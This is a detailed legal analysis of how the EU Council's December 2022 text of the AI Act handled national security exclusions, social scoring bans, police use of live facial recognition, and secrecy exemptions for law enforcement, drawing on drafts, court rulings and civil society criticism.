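# Police, biometric and national security exemptions in the EU Council's 2022 text of the AI Act

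## The 2021 proposal and the drafts that the Czech presidency inherited

The Artificial Intelligence Act is the European Union's general law on AI. The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed it on 21 April 2021 as COM(2021) 206. On 6 December 2022, after half a year of talks chaired by Czechia, the governments of the member states agreed on their own version. It left national security, defence and military uses outside the law, widened the cases in which police could use live facial recognition, and banned social scoring by private companies as well as by public bodies. Czechia added some of this during its presidency, but the rest was already in the draft when it took the chair in July 2022.

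The Act is a regulation, a kind of EU law that applies directly in every member state. The European Commission's *Explanatory Memorandum* justifies that choice on the grounds that some governments were already considering their own AI rules, and differing national laws would have split the single market and left companies unsure of their duties.

The proposal sets stricter rules for riskier AI systems. It bans a short list of practices, one of them with exceptions. Companies may sell and authorities may use high-risk systems that meet a set of duties on data quality, documentation, human oversight, accuracy and registration in an EU database. An annex lists many of these systems by area, including hiring, school admissions, creditworthiness checks and policing. Makers of high-risk systems would mostly check their own compliance. Some other systems, such as chatbots, carry only a duty of openness,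 so that users know they are dealing with a machine. The rest, such as spam filters, carry no duties. According to *Europe fit for the digital age*, the European Commission's press release on the proposal, the vast majority of AI systems fall into this last group.

The Act can exempt a use of AI from these rules through either an exclusion or an exception. An exclusion puts the use outside the Act altogether, so an intelligence service that relies on one faces none of the Act's bans or duties for that use. An exception lifts only one particular ban or duty, usually under conditions that a police force relying on it must still meet.

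### How the governments reach a position

The Commission can propose a law, but the European Parliament and the Council, where the ministers of the member states sit, must both accept the same text before it becomes law. A Parliament briefing, *Artificial intelligence act*, describes the two as "on equal footing". In Parliament, the committees on the internal market and on civil liberties jointly prepared a report for the whole house to vote on. The Council's counterpart to that vote is the general approach, the common position that governments agree before they negotiate with Parliament. Parliament, the Council and the Commission then work out the final law in closed negotiations known as trilogues. The text of December 2022 was therefore the governments' opening position, and Parliament had not yet settled its own.

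The Council presidency passes from one member state to the next every six months. Portugal, Slovenia, France and Czechia each held it while the Council was working on the Act. The presidency chairs the meetings and sets their pace, but it cannot adopt anything by itself. It circulates a redraft, known as a compromise text, and revises it after the other governments comment. In October 2021, for instance, Slovenia asked for written comments on the first 29 articles. It received them from 18 member states and based its draft on those and on the discussions among national officials.

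Czechia began with a policy options paper, which officials debated on 5 July 2022, and then produced three compromise texts and a final version. The covering note sent to ministers with that version, the Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2022), gives the dates. On 18 November Coreper, the committee of member states' ambassadors, agreed unanimously to pass the text on unchanged. Every government had therefore accepted the wording before the ministers met, so a clause drafted by Czech officials does not necessarily reflect a Czech preference.

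Ivan Bartoš, deputy prime minister for digitalisation, led the Czech side. His party, the Pirate Party, campaigns on digital rights. Before the presidency began, he told the Euractiv journalist Luca Bertuzzi that he wanted "a general approach during our presidency" on both the AI Act and another bill, the Data Act, according to a summary of the interview by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals.

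### The Commission's wording in April 2021

Article 2(3) of the Commission's proposal excluded from the Act any AI system "developed or used exclusively for military purposes" and did not mention national security. Recital 12 was narrower, confining the exclusion to military uses that fall under the EU's common foreign and security policy. (Recitals are the numbered paragraphs at the front of an EU law that explain the articles and guide their interpretation but are not themselves rules.) The governments soon rewrote both the article and the recital.

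Remote biometric identification means identifying people at a distance, without their active involvement, by comparing their faces or other bodily data with a database. It is called "real-time" when it uses live images and "post" when it uses recordings after a significant delay. The Commission's proposal classed both kinds as high-risk. Article 5(1)(d) would have banned only real-time identification by law enforcement in publicly accessible spaces, with exceptions for finding victims of crime, averting certain threats to life or terrorist attacks, and tracking down suspects in serious cases. A shopping centre that scanned faces for its own purposes would not have come under the ban, though data protection law would still have applied.

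The Commission gave two reasons for singling out live biometric identification by police. It may make a large part of the population feel constantly watched and so deter people from joining protests. Its effects are also immediate, which leaves officers little chance to check a match before they stop somebody.

The Commission proposed to ban only public authorities from social scoring, which means rating people by their behaviour or character in a way that leads to them being treated badly without justification or in unrelated contexts.

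### What Slovenia and France changed

Slovenia drafted the first compromise text, dated 29 November 2021, which covered Articles 1 to 7, including the Act's scope and its list of banned practices. The Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2021) added "or national security" to the exclusion for systems developed or used exclusively for military purposes. The presidency justified this with Article 4(2) of the Treaty on European Union, under which national security remains the sole responsibility of each member state.

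Malgieri and Tiani (2021) pointed out in *How the EU Council is rewriting the AI Act* that a biometric recognition system built for national security would now escape the ban in Article 5 as well as every other duty. They argued that its builders might then leave out safeguards from the start, and that the system could make more mistakes once in use. In its position paper *Scope of the EU Artificial Intelligence Act (AIA)*, which the campaign groups European Digital Rights (EDRi) and Access Now endorsed, the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law objected to the word "exclusively". It argued that nobody can say in advance which technology will serve national security alone, because intelligence services and police pursue overlapping aims with the same tools. Its example was Pegasus, spyware nominally for national security that governments had allegedly also used in law enforcement.

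The word "exclusively" narrows the exclusion, at least on paper, since a tool that its makers also sell to police is not exclusively for national security. But Slovenia's recital 12 left a gap. It brought a military system back under the Act if someone used it for other purposes, but had no such sentence for national security systems. The December 2022 wording is much longer and also covers defence.

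Slovenia also "slightly extended", in its own words, the list of purposes for which police could use live identification. The additions included threats to health and to critical infrastructure. It allowed other bodies to run the systems on behalf of police, and it removed crime analytics, software that searches large sets of police data for patterns, from the high-risk list. But it tightened the rule on emergencies. The Commission would have let officers in an emergency ask for authorisation during or after the use of a live system. Slovenia required them to ask without undue delay while the system was running, and to switch it off at once if authorisation was refused.

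France took over in January 2022 and redrafted the rest, Articles 8 to 85. Its most contested addition allowed police to put a high-risk system into service before the national authority had authorised it, in a "duly justified situation of urgency for exceptional reasons of public security", provided that they sought authorisation afterwards. EDRi's *The EU AI Act and fundamental rights*, published in early 2022, calls this another "worrying national security loophole". The clause is more precisely an exception, because it postpones a check on a system that remains under the Act, whereas Slovenia's exclusion removes the system from the Act. The practical concern is still valid, because an authority that later refuses permission cannot undo what police have already done with the system.

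On 15 June 2022 France issued a consolidated draft of the whole law, the Council of the European Union's *Proposition de Règlement du Parlement européen et du Conseil* (2022). Czechia began its work from that draft two weeks later.

Two of the changes for which the Czech text became known, the national security exclusion and the wider ban on social scoring, therefore date from November 2021. In their covering note of November 2022, the ambassadors compared the final text with the Commission's proposal, not the drafts in between, so anyone who read only the note would think the Czech presidency had introduced both changes. The note's sentence on social scoring repeats the one in Slovenia's note almost word for word.

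### Social scoring by companies as well as authorities

Article 5(1)(c) of the Commission's proposal banned AI systems that public authorities, or others on their behalf, used to evaluate or classify "the trustworthiness of natural persons" over a period of time, based on their social behaviour or on known or predicted personal or personality characteristics. The ban applied only if the resulting score led to one of two kinds of unfavourable treatment.

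The text of December 2022 drops the references to authorities and to "trustworthiness" from the clause. It bans anyone from selling, supplying or using AI systems for "the evaluation or classification of natural persons". The original wording would not have covered a private firm working for private clients, and a firm could also have argued that it was measuring reliability, risk or suitability rather than trustworthiness. Malgieri and Tiani had found both deletions in the Slovenian text, and they read the extension to companies as a possible first answer to commentators who had thought the proposal too soft on private actors. Slovenia explained in a progress report, another Council of the European Union paper with the same title, that the ban should not stop at the public sector. Parliament's negotiators took the same approach, as Bertuzzi reported after their session of 15 February 2023.

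The two tests for detrimental treatment hardly changed between the versions. A score fails the first if it leads to detrimental treatment of people in a social context unrelated to the one the data came from. It fails the second if the treatment is unjustified, or disproportionate to the behaviour or its gravity. Failing either test is enough, so a score used only in its original context can still be illegal if the penalty is too harsh.

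The last sentence of Recital 17, also Slovenian in origin, states that the ban should not affect lawful evaluation of people "for one or more specific purpose in compliance with the law".

Suppose a letting platform collects two years of an applicant's social media posts, uses an AI system to turn them into a score, and passes the score to landlords, who turn away anyone with a low one. The Commission's wording would not have covered this, since the platform is a private company and no authority commissioned the work. Under the December 2022 wording, the refusal probably fails the first test, because the applicant wrote the posts for friends and a tenancy is a different context. If the applicant lost the flat because of a run of party photographs, the refusal probably fails the second test too. The platform's best defence is recital 17, because choosing tenants is a specific purpose. But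 the recital protects only lawful evaluation, so the platform would have to show that data protection law allowed it to collect the posts.

By contrast, a bank's ordinary credit score falls under neither test. The bank uses income, debts and past repayments to decide on a loan, so the data and the decision belong to the same context. A higher interest rate after several missed payments is hardly disproportionate. Recital 17 also fits this kind of scoring well. The system is still high-risk, so the bank and its supplier have duties.

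Harder cases lie between these two. In recital 37 the Commission explained that credit scoring is high-risk because a score can decide whether someone gets housing, electricity or a telephone contract. It evidently expected credit scores to be used outside lending and did not regard every such use as banned. Yet the first test forbids bad treatment in "unrelated" contexts, and neither version defines that word. People could disagree about whether a record of loan repayments is related to renting a flat, whereas the party photographs leave no such doubt.

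The recital's phrase "in compliance with the law" is ambiguous. If "the law" includes the AI Act, the sentence protects only practices that the ban doesn't cover, so it adds nothing. If it means only other laws, a government could exempt a scoring scheme from the ban by passing a statute to authorize it. The first reading is more natural because a recital cannot override an article, but a public body defending its system would have good reason to argue for the second.

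EDRi had asked for the extension to private actors and welcomed Slovenia's decision to add it. It also welcomed the removal of what it called "vague and unhelpful references" to trustworthiness and to scoring for "general purposes", a phrase from the Commission's recital. Removing "general purposes" changes less than it seems to, because recital 17's protection for specific purposes restores much of the same distinction.

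EDRi also doubted whether the ban, as drafted, would address the many scoring systems that already harm and discriminate against people, "including in social welfare provision". Extending the ban to companies did nothing for people on benefits, because it had covered public authorities since the first proposal. The ban's tests also support EDRi's doubt. A welfare office might use its own benefit records to score claimants for risk of fraud, then send inspectors to those with high scores. The data would stay in their original context, so the scoring would not meet the first test for a ban. The office could also cite recital 17, because detecting fraud is a specific purpose and often one that national law prescribes. A claimant would have to rely on the second test alone, by showing that repeated inspections or a frozen payment were unjustified or disproportionate to his or her behaviour.

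## The exclusion of national security, defence and military uses, 2022

Article 2(3) excludes national security, defence and military uses from the Act, so the ban on social scoring would not stop an intelligence service from scoring people to protect national security. The Czech presidency kept the national security part of this exclusion from Slovenia's draft and rewrote almost all the text around it.

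### The Czech drafts, June to December

Czech officials had prepared a discussion paper by 17 June 2022, two weeks before their presidency began, for a 5 July debate in the Council's working party on telecommunications. The draft they inherited excluded systems "developed or used exclusively for military or national security purposes". According to the Council of the EU's *Presidency options paper for the policy orientation debate* (2022), a "vast majority" of governments strongly supported naming national security in the exclusion, although some wanted its meaning made clearer.

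The paper offered governments four versions of the sentence. They could keep it as it was, delete the word "exclusively", replace "developed or used" with "placed on the market or put into service", or make both changes. (In the Act, placing a system on the market means making it available in the EU for the first time. Putting it into service means supplying it for first use, including the provider's own use.) Dropping "developed" made no practical difference, because the Act did not regulate development. Dropping "exclusively" was riskier, and the officials warned that it could leave people unsure which systems the Act excluded. No version would have removed national security from the clause, although the same paper did offer a return to the Commission's proposed definition of AI. The governments had evidently already decided to have the exclusion and were choosing how to word it.

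The second compromise text followed in July, with comments due by 2 September. In the Council of the EU's *Presidency compromise text for Artificial Intelligence Act* (2022), the drafters took the market terms from the options paper and added "if and insofar". "Exclusively" was either dropped or kept only in square brackets. The drafters also went beyond all four options. The clause now depended on the purpose of an activity instead of the purpose of a system, named defence, and applied "regardless of the type of entity" involved. A second paragraph dealt with systems abroad. The trade news site Biometric Update, in *Czech presidency hopes to shape AI Act*, attributed the clarification to requests from certain member states.

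The July clause excluded systems sold or put into service for national security. But an agency might buy a commercial product on general sale, which would make it a "user" with duties under the Act. A separate Article 2(3a) therefore exempted bodies engaged in military, defence or national security activities from the obligations on users, though the system itself remained under the Act. This left room for argument about whether the exemption covered the bans in Article 5, which are not obviously "obligations" of users.

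The third text, which officials discussed on 22 and 29 September, kept this arrangement. In the fourth, of 19 October, the drafters added use to the list in Article 2(3) and deleted Article 2(3a), which they no longer needed. In its covering note, the Council presented the addition as a way to match Article 1, which lists use among the things that the Act regulates. But the addition also turned an exception into an exclusion, so an agency that used a commercial product for national security would no longer have to comply with any part of the Act, including Article 5.

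Officials discussed the fourth text on 25 October and 8 November, and governments sent in final remarks, but Article 2(3) did not change before Coreper approved the text on 18 November and ministers adopted it on 6 December.

Coreper's vote was unanimous, but France still used the meeting to insist on the exclusion. Maggiore, Miñano and Schumann (2025) of Investigate Europe obtained the minutes, and their article *France spearheads member state campaign to dilute European AI regulation* quotes the French representative: "The exclusion of security and defence … must be maintained at all costs." They interpret the remark as an attempt to widen a clause that would have let only the military conduct surveillance in public spaces. That does not match the text the ambassadors had, because the Czech drafts had excluded national security activities by any type of entity since July. France was asking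 the other member states to keep the existing exclusion, probably with the coming negotiations with Parliament in mind. The minutes are good evidence that France cared a great deal about the clause, but they do little to show that France wrote it.

### The clause phrase by phrase

Under the first paragraph of the final Article 2(3), the Act does not apply to AI systems "if and insofar" as someone places them on the market, puts them into service or uses them for certain activities. The exclusion therefore depends on each use. When police and an intelligence service run the same system, the Act now covers the police use but not the intelligence service's, whereas it would have covered both under the word "exclusively". The new test avoids the prediction about future uses that the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ECNL) had objected to, but does so by excluding more uses.

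The phrase "with or without modification" lets an agency use a product as bought or adapt it. Elsewhere in the Council's text, a substantially modified system counts as a new one, and Article 23a sets out when someone other than the maker takes on the maker's responsibilities. Without the phrase, a critic could have argued that an agency that retrained a commercial system on its own photographs had become responsible for it under the Act.

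The exclusion applies "regardless of the type of entity carrying out those activities". Recital -12a, which accompanies the clause, gives public and private bodies as the example, so the exclusion covers a company working for an intelligence service as well as the service itself. The phrase also means that the Act would not apply to a police unit when it carries out a genuine national security task, but would apply to an intelligence service when it helps with a burglary inquiry.

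The clause excludes any activity that EU law does not reach. It then adds that national security, defence and military work falls outside the Act "in any event". Because of the words "in any event", a government only has to show that its activity concerns national security, and does not also have to show that the activity falls outside EU law.

In an open letter of 17 October 2022, *Ensure fundamental rights protections in the Council position on the AI Act*, eleven organisations, including Access Now, EDRi, ECNL and Amnesty's technology arm, asked Bartoš and the other ministers responsible to replace the "blanket exemption" for national security with one limited to systems outside the scope of EU law. They warned that public bodies could use intrusive AI, including for mass surveillance, with "no special limitations or safeguards" whenever they invoked national security. They also made demands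 on biometrics and police transparency.

Half of what the letter asked for had been in the draft since July, three months earlier, when the text included activities outside the scope of EU law. The letter still described the clause as covering systems "developed or used" for national security. The signatories' request amounted to deleting everything from "and in any event" onwards. A government would then have had to argue that a particular use lay outside EU law, and the EU's Court of Justice would have had the final say. The December text kept "in any event", and the fourth draft had already taken the clause further from the letter's position by adding use. That draft appeared only two days after the letter, so the drafters can hardly have taken the letter into account by then, but they had another month to do so and did not change the clause.

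The Act normally applies to companies outside the EU if somebody uses their system's output inside it, but the second paragraph of Article 2(3) removes that rule for the excluded activities. If an intelligence service sends photographs to a firm overseas, which runs them through a system that nobody sells in the EU and sends back a list of names, neither the firm nor the service has any duties under the Act. A lawyer from the European People's Party group in Parliament, speaking anonymously, told Maggiore and colleagues that France could ask the Chinese government to take satellite pictures and sell it the data. The Act would not regulate the satellite pictures themselves, but the paragraph would exempt an AI analysis of them.

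### One face-matching system, several uses

Recital -12a covers systems that serve more than one purpose. Suppose a company sells a police force software that compares faces in camera footage with a database. This is law enforcement, so the Act applies. The system is high-risk, so the company must test and document it, and the police have duties as its users.

An intelligence service then buys the same software to look for foreign agents. The Act does not cover this use, whether or not the service adapts the software. The company still has to comply with the Act because it sells for both excluded and ordinary purposes, so the service gets a tested and documented product. However, the Act does not oblige the service to follow the instructions or arrange human oversight. A company that sold only to intelligence services would not have to comply with the Act.

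The exclusion still applies if the service hires a private contractor to run the searches, because the type of entity makes no difference. The Act would apply to the contractor again as soon as it ran the software for another client, such as a shopping centre.

If the intelligence service lends its copy of the software to the police to find a robbery suspect, the Act applies again, even if the loan lasts only a week. The recital covers systems used "temporarily or permanently" for other purposes, including law enforcement and public security. It requires whoever uses the system for the new purpose, rather than the company that built it, to ensure that the system complies, unless it already does. In this case it probably does, provided that the service's own changes have not made it non-compliant. But if the company had built the software only for the intelligence service, the police would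 be responsible for the compliance of a system whose training data and test results they might never have seen.

It is less clear whether the Act applies if the service runs the search itself and gives the police only a name. If the police asked for the search in a criminal case, its purpose was law enforcement and the Act should apply. If the service searched for its own reasons and later passed the name on, the system was used only for national security, and the recital has no rule for police use of the result.

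The article's words "if and insofar" are enough to separate the service's use of a system from the police's. But the instruction that police should bring a borrowed system into compliance appears only in the recital, and a recital cannot create duties by itself.

### The dispute over Article 4(2)

In recital -12a the Council relied mainly on Slovenia's earlier argument that Article 4(2) of the Treaty on European Union leaves national security to the member states. For national security, it also cited the operational needs of national security work and the national rules that already govern it. For military and defence uses, it cited the special character of defence policy and argued that public international law is a more suitable framework for AI in the use of lethal force.

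Douwe Korff, a scholar of international law, argued against such an exclusion in an opinion for ECNL. The EU's Court of Justice has also refused to read Article 4(2) so broadly. In *Privacy International* and *La Quadrature du Net*, both of 6 October 2020, the Court considered British, French and Belgian rules that made telecoms companies keep customers' data or pass it to security agencies. Governments argued that EU law did not apply to these rules because they served national security. The Court held that member states are responsible for their own security, but that a measure is not exempt from EU law merely because it serves that aim. It distinguished these rules from cases where a state intercepts communications itself without imposing duties on companies, which the directive in question leaves to national law.

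Plixavra Vogiatzoglou, a researcher at the University of Amsterdam, told Maggiore and colleagues how she reads the Court's rulings of 2020 and 2022. Private companies involved in national security work remain subject to EU law, a state has to justify any exception, and courts must interpret it very restrictively. (The reporters' own summary, that the judgments found French telecoms companies in breach of EU law, is loose. In 2020 the Court was ruling on the national laws that bound the companies.)

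The privacy directive in the 2020 cases excluded activities outside EU law, "and in any case" activities concerning defence and state security. The Court took this to mean activities of the state itself, so the directive still applied to the companies. The Council used nearly the same formula in Article 2(3) but added "regardless of the type of entity carrying out those activities". Whatever the drafters intended, this addition makes the Court's earlier reading much harder to repeat. In the face-matching example, the doubt is about whether the exclusion covers the contractor, since the service's own searches look more like a state acting by its own means.

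*The AI Act National Security Exception* (Vogiatzoglou, 2024) argues that the exclusion in the adopted Act, which grew out of the Czech clause, contravenes the case law, and that a future ruling could bring the Act back into line. "Contravenes" may be too strong, because the Court was interpreting a directive that legislators had already passed and did not hold that they must regulate everything within their power. They could choose to leave contractors out of a new law. But the rulings do weaken the Council's claim that Article 4(2) is a reason for leaving them out, and the Court could still interpret "national security" narrowly without striking anything down.

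Other laws continue to apply. Vogiatzoglou points out on Verfassungsblog, a forum for constitutional lawyers, that the AI Act complements EU data protection law. The data protection statutes also exclude national security, but within limits. A contractor that matched the faces of people in the EU might therefore have to answer to a data protection authority even if it had no obligations under the AI Act.

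Anton Ekker, a Dutch digital rights lawyer, expects the exemptions in the final Act to have little practical effect. He told Maggiore and colleagues that it is wrong to treat an exception as a permission, because national constitutions still protect fundamental rights. He is right about the law, which undercuts the reporters' own statement that police with national security concerns could "freely" target demonstrations. Rosamunde van Brakel, who teaches legal and ethical issues of AI at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, was less reassured. She said that oversight mostly begins after a violation, and that public-sector AI often affects vulnerable people who are in no position to complain or do not trust that anyone will take a complaint seriously.

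Van Brakel's point seems to me the stronger one on practical effect.

The Act requires testing before first use, such as measuring a face-matching system's error rate, for systems sold to police. The exclusion removes this requirement for systems sold only to intelligence services. Constitutions do not generally require such testing, although a constitutional court may condemn a surveillance programme years after it began.

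### Telling national security from policing

The exclusion depends on the distinction between law enforcement and national security, but the Council text defines only "law enforcement". The definition, in Article 3, includes preventing threats to public security, and stopping a bomb plot plainly fits both terms.

In *La Quadrature du Net*, the Court of Justice linked national security to activities that could seriously destabilise a country's basic structures, such as terrorism, and distinguished these from even serious threats to public security. In *G.D.*, an Irish case of April 2022, it refused to treat serious crime as equivalent to a threat to national security. By that standard, an operation against car thieves or an ordinary drug gang would stay under the AI Act. But these judgments concern data retention, and in practice an agency is the first to classify its own operation.

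In *The AI Act isn't enough* (2025), published by EDRi, the Slovenian group Danes je nov dan sees a substantial risk of abuse in the "often-blurry line" between national security and other work by law enforcement agencies. In *The AI Act National Security Exception*, Vogiatzoglou also finds the line hard to draw, in institutions as well as in definitions, but suggests that this difficulty might limit the exclusion's impact. Recital -12a gives this some support, because a maker whose product serves both purposes has to comply with the Act, so greater overlap between the two kinds of work means fewer products escape it altogether. The overlap does less to limit the exclusion for an agency's own use, since the agency can describe a mixed operation by whichever purpose suits it.

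In 2025 Hungary criminalised participation in Pride events and deployed facial recognition against protesters. According to *When National Security Becomes a Shield for Evading AI Accountability*, an article in Tech Policy Press, this may directly breach Article 5 of the Act. That argument works only if the operation counts as policing. If the government had called it national security, a protester would first have had to persuade a court that the label was wrong, perhaps without seeing the evidence behind it. The Court's 2020 description of national security would help the protester, because a Pride march does not threaten to destabilise a state.

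## Wider police use of live facial recognition, and more secrecy, 2022

The AI Act applies to operations that count as policing rather than national security, and Article 5(1)(d) limits how police may use live facial recognition in them. The Council of the European Union's December 2022 text keeps the Commission's ban, with exceptions where police strictly need live identification to find victims of crime, prevent certain threats or pursue people in serious criminal cases. But the governments reworded all three purposes, and most of their changes gave police more freedom. The ambassadors' covering note says only that the text "clarifies" the purposes.

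### The three purposes, reworded

The rule on victims hardly changed. The Commission had proposed allowing targeted searches for specific potential victims of crime, "including missing children". The Council removed the mention of missing children from the article but kept it in recital 19. Missing children had only been an example, so police could still search for a child they believed had been abducted.

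The Commission would have required a threat to be "specific, substantial and imminent" and to endanger somebody's life or physical safety. Slovenia had already added threats to health and to critical infrastructure, which could include a power grid. The December text also omits the word "imminent". That deletion probably matters more than the additions, because police could now use live facial recognition against a threat that is real but months away. The deletion looks deliberate, since the word still appears in Article 47(1a), the urgency clause for unapproved high-risk systems.

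The Commission's sentence left it unclear whether a terrorist attack also had to be imminent. The Commission's own summary, quoted in AI Business' *EU Unveils Draft Rules that Ban AI Systems Posing a ‘Clear Threat’*, refers to an "imminent terrorist threat", which suggests that it had to be. The Council's version lists "the prevention of terrorist attacks" separately, so none of the adjectives apply to it.

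In criminal cases, the Commission would have let police look for "a perpetrator or suspect" of certain offences. The offence had to be among the 32 kinds listed in the EU's law on the European arrest warrant, such as murder and human trafficking, and national law had to set a maximum sentence of at least three years. The Council added any other specific offence with a maximum of at least five years. It also let police look for somebody in order to carry out a sentence, for example a convicted man who never reported to prison, though the Commission's wording arguably covered him already as a perpetrator. And it replaced "a perpetrator or suspect" with "a natural person", which could include a witness whom police want to question.

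Despite these changes, recital 19 still mentions only perpetrators and suspects, and only listed offences that carry a maximum sentence of at least three years. The five-year rule would still apply because it is in the article. But a judge could use the recital to interpret the vaguer phrase "a natural person", and refuse a live search for a witness.

"Clarifies" is therefore a fair description of the words about carrying out a sentence, but a poor one of the five-year rule, which permits searches that the Commission would have banned.

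AlgorithmWatch, EDRi, Access Now and eight other organisations called for a ban without exceptions in their October 2022 letter to Bartoš, reprinted in AlgorithmWatch's *Civil society open letter demands to ensure fundamental rights protections*. The ban would cover identification both live and after the fact, and would apply to everyone, not only police. The Council defends the exceptions in recital 19, saying that each permitted purpose serves a public interest important enough to outweigh the risks.

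### Approval, urgency and national law

Even for a permitted purpose, police may use live identification only if their member state has passed a law that allows it and specifies the purposes and offences it covers. The ban applies in full in any country without such a law. The Commission had proposed the same rule.

Police then need approval for each use from a judge or an independent administrative authority. The judge or authority must find, from "objective evidence or clear indications", that the use is necessary and proportionate, and must weigh the harm that might occur without the system against the consequences for everyone it scans. Each use must be limited in time, place and the people it targets. Recital 20 adds that the reference database, the set of faces the system looks for, should suit the case. For example, police searching for a missing child should not also use the system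 to look for everyone with an outstanding warrant.

In an emergency, police may switch the system on before getting approval. The Council was stricter than the Commission on this point because it kept Slovenia's rule that police must request approval during use and stop at once if it is refused.

The Council's rule does not, however, require police to delete the matches they made before a refusal. Article 47(1a) does require police to discard all results immediately if they put a high-risk system into service without authorisation and the authority then refuses it. Someone arrested in the first hour of an unapproved live search would have to rely on other laws to challenge the use of the match.

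The words "or on their behalf", which Slovenia had added to the ban, also made it stricter in one respect. The Commission defined law enforcement as activities by law enforcement authorities, so one could argue that a private security firm working for them fell outside the ban. Under the Council's text, the firm may run the cameras, but only under the same conditions as the police.

The Council of the European Union also weakened the Commission's proposed requirement that at least two people confirm a match before anyone acts on it, which covered post identification as well. According to its October covering note, the Council extended an exception from this check to police and immigration authorities. In the December text, the check does not apply to them where EU or national law considers it disproportionate. The Council gave no reason in the note, although recital 48 warns against "unnecessary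 burden or delays". The same recital justifies the check by the serious consequences of a wrong match, which are surely greatest when the person acting on it can make an arrest.

### A burglary under both texts

Suppose a burglar breaks into a flat and a camera in the stairwell records his face. Police do not know his name, but they believe he passes through the main railway station most mornings, and they want to use live facial recognition on the station's cameras to find him. Under national law, burglary carries a maximum sentence of five years in prison. Ordinary burglary is not on the European arrest warrant list, although organised or armed robbery is.

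Under the Commission's text, the police could not do this. The offence is not on the list, so its maximum sentence makes no difference, and no judge could approve the search.

Under the Council's text, the police could at least ask for permission. A maximum sentence of exactly five years is enough, provided that the country has a law on live identification that covers burglary. A judge would then have to decide whether catching one burglar justifies scanning thousands of commuters. Many judges would presumably refuse, or allow it for one morning at one entrance. They might decide differently if police linked the man to thirty burglaries, or if he had threatened to come back and hurt someone.

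National law sets maximum sentences, so the five-year rule also lets parliaments widen the exception. A parliament that raised the maximum sentence for shoplifting from four years to five could add shoplifting to its list. The Commission's version did not allow this, because a government cannot change the arrest warrant list by itself.

### What the ban left out

Both texts ban only live identification. In the burglary case, police could instead take yesterday's recordings from the station and search them for the burglar's face. The system would be high-risk, so it would have to log each search and the database it used. But the AI Act would not require a judge's approval or limit searches to crimes that carry a sentence of a certain length. Only data protection law and national rules would limit the search.

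The Council kept the Commission's two reasons for treating live identification more strictly, which were the lack of time to check a match and the feeling of being watched. The first is a real difference, but recordings can make people feel watched too. A demonstrator who knows that police can search the footage next week has much the same reason to stay at home. Facial recognition and other biometrics interfere with the rights to private life, freedom of expression and equality (Ni Loideain, 2021), and a delay does not by itself protect any of them. The October letter has the better argument on this point, at least for some limit on searches of recordings, if not for a total ban.

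The Council's text also made the boundary between live and post identification less firm. The Commission's definition of real-time identification expressly included short delays, so that police could not avoid the ban by briefly holding back images. The Council moved this point to recital 8, and its article covers only identification that happens "instantaneously or near instantaneously". Neither text defines a "significant delay" in minutes or hours.

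Public bodies that use live identification for purposes other than law enforcement are outside the ban, as are private firms acting for themselves. A hospital, for example, would not need approval under Article 5 to use it to find patients who had wandered off. Recital 24 leaves such cases to data protection law, which generally prohibits identifying people by their biometric data but has exceptions.

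The ban does not apply to police in prisons or border control areas, because Recital 9 excludes these places from the meaning of "publicly accessible spaces". Under the recital, an airport may contain both publicly accessible and excluded areas, so police might need a judge's approval to scan faces in the departures hall but not at passport control.

The ban would not have applied equally in every country either. *FR in EC Draft Regulation* (2021), a compilation of the proposal's provisions on facial recognition, records that the Commission based the ban on Article 16 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which concerns data protection. Denmark has an opt-out from such rules in police and criminal justice matters, and Ireland has a partial one. Recitals 25 and 26 therefore exempt Denmark from the ban, and exempt Ireland in some areas of police and judicial cooperation.

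### "Remote" and the fingerprint problem

The ban depends on the definition of remote biometric identification, which changed twice. An earlier draft deleted "remote" from the term and "at a distance" from the definition, and gave examples of systems the definition did not cover. In the fourth draft, of 19 October, the Czech presidency restored both expressions and removed the examples.

The covering note explains why "remote" was restored to the definition, but not why it had been deleted. Without the word, people had begun to doubt whether the definition also covered other ways of identifying somebody, such as fingerprint systems. Read literally, the rules might have required a police officer to get a judge's approval before checking a man's fingerprints on a portable scanner in the street, because the officer would be identifying him immediately, in a public place, for law enforcement.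 The presidency also specified that remote identification happens without people's "active involvement", and putting a finger on a scanner is active involvement.

This change was reasonable, since the October letter called for a ban on "remote" identification and the signatories were not trying to stop fingerprint checks. The new wording is less clear about an officer who points a phone at the face of someone standing a metre away, because the definition says only "typically at a distance". Recital 19 says that if the person refuses to give a name or cannot prove it, police may identify them without prior authorisation under the Act.

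### Sensitive operational data

In its third draft, of September 2022, the Czech presidency exempted "sensitive operational data" from duties in six articles. Statewatch, a group that monitors policing and civil liberties in Europe, examined each exemption in *Council Presidency seeks more secrecy over police use of AI technology*. All six exemptions are in the December text. Two concern regulatory sandboxes, which are supervised settings where developers can test new AI systems.

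| Article | The duty | Whose data is exempt |
|---|---|---|
| 29(4) | Users tell the supplier about risks and serious incidents | Police |
| 47(2) | National authorities tell the Commission and other governments when they allow a system into service before its checks are complete | Police |
| 53(5) | National authorities publish yearly reports on sandboxes | Police, border, immigration and asylum authorities |
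| 54(1)(j) | Sandbox participants publish a summary of projects that use personal data | Police, border, immigration and asylum authorities |
| 61(2) | Makers collect data on how their systems perform in use | Police |
| 70(2) | National authorities and the Commission exchange information | Police, border, immigration and asylum authorities |

In its December covering note, the Council says the reason is the need to respect the confidentiality of police activities. There is good reason to keep the details of a live murder inquiry from a system's maker, but the text never defines the term. Statewatch asked whether it covered only the data or also the algorithms and systems that process it. The October letter warned that such vague wording would lead to "blanket exemptions" and asked the Council to remove it.

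Suppose a face-matching system keeps confusing women from one ethnic group, and police stop several innocent people. Article 29(4) obliges the police to tell the supplier. On a narrow reading of the exemption, they must still report the fault but may leave out names, places and images. The wording favours this reading because it exempts data, not whole incidents. On a broad reading, every match from a real operation is operational data, and the police need to report almost nothing. The supplier, which cannot insist on the data under Article 61(2) either, might then keep selling the faulty system to other forces. The police would be the first to choose between the two readings, and a supplier is unlikely to sue its own customer to challenge that choice.

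### The public register and the high-risk list

The EU database of high-risk systems was meant to show the public which systems are on the market. The Commission would have required makers to register police systems there too. The Council made the database more useful by requiring public authorities to record which systems they use, and in its covering note it presents this as an increase in transparency. But the Council exempted police, border, immigration and asylum authorities.

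The October letter objected to this exemption, and to a proposal to let makers of such systems leave the intended purpose out of the register. The presidency's next draft, two days later, went further and exempted the makers from registering high-risk systems for law enforcement, migration, asylum and border control at all. The October covering note describes the change without giving a reason. In December the governments referred more generally to the "particular specificities" of law enforcement and to confidentiality.

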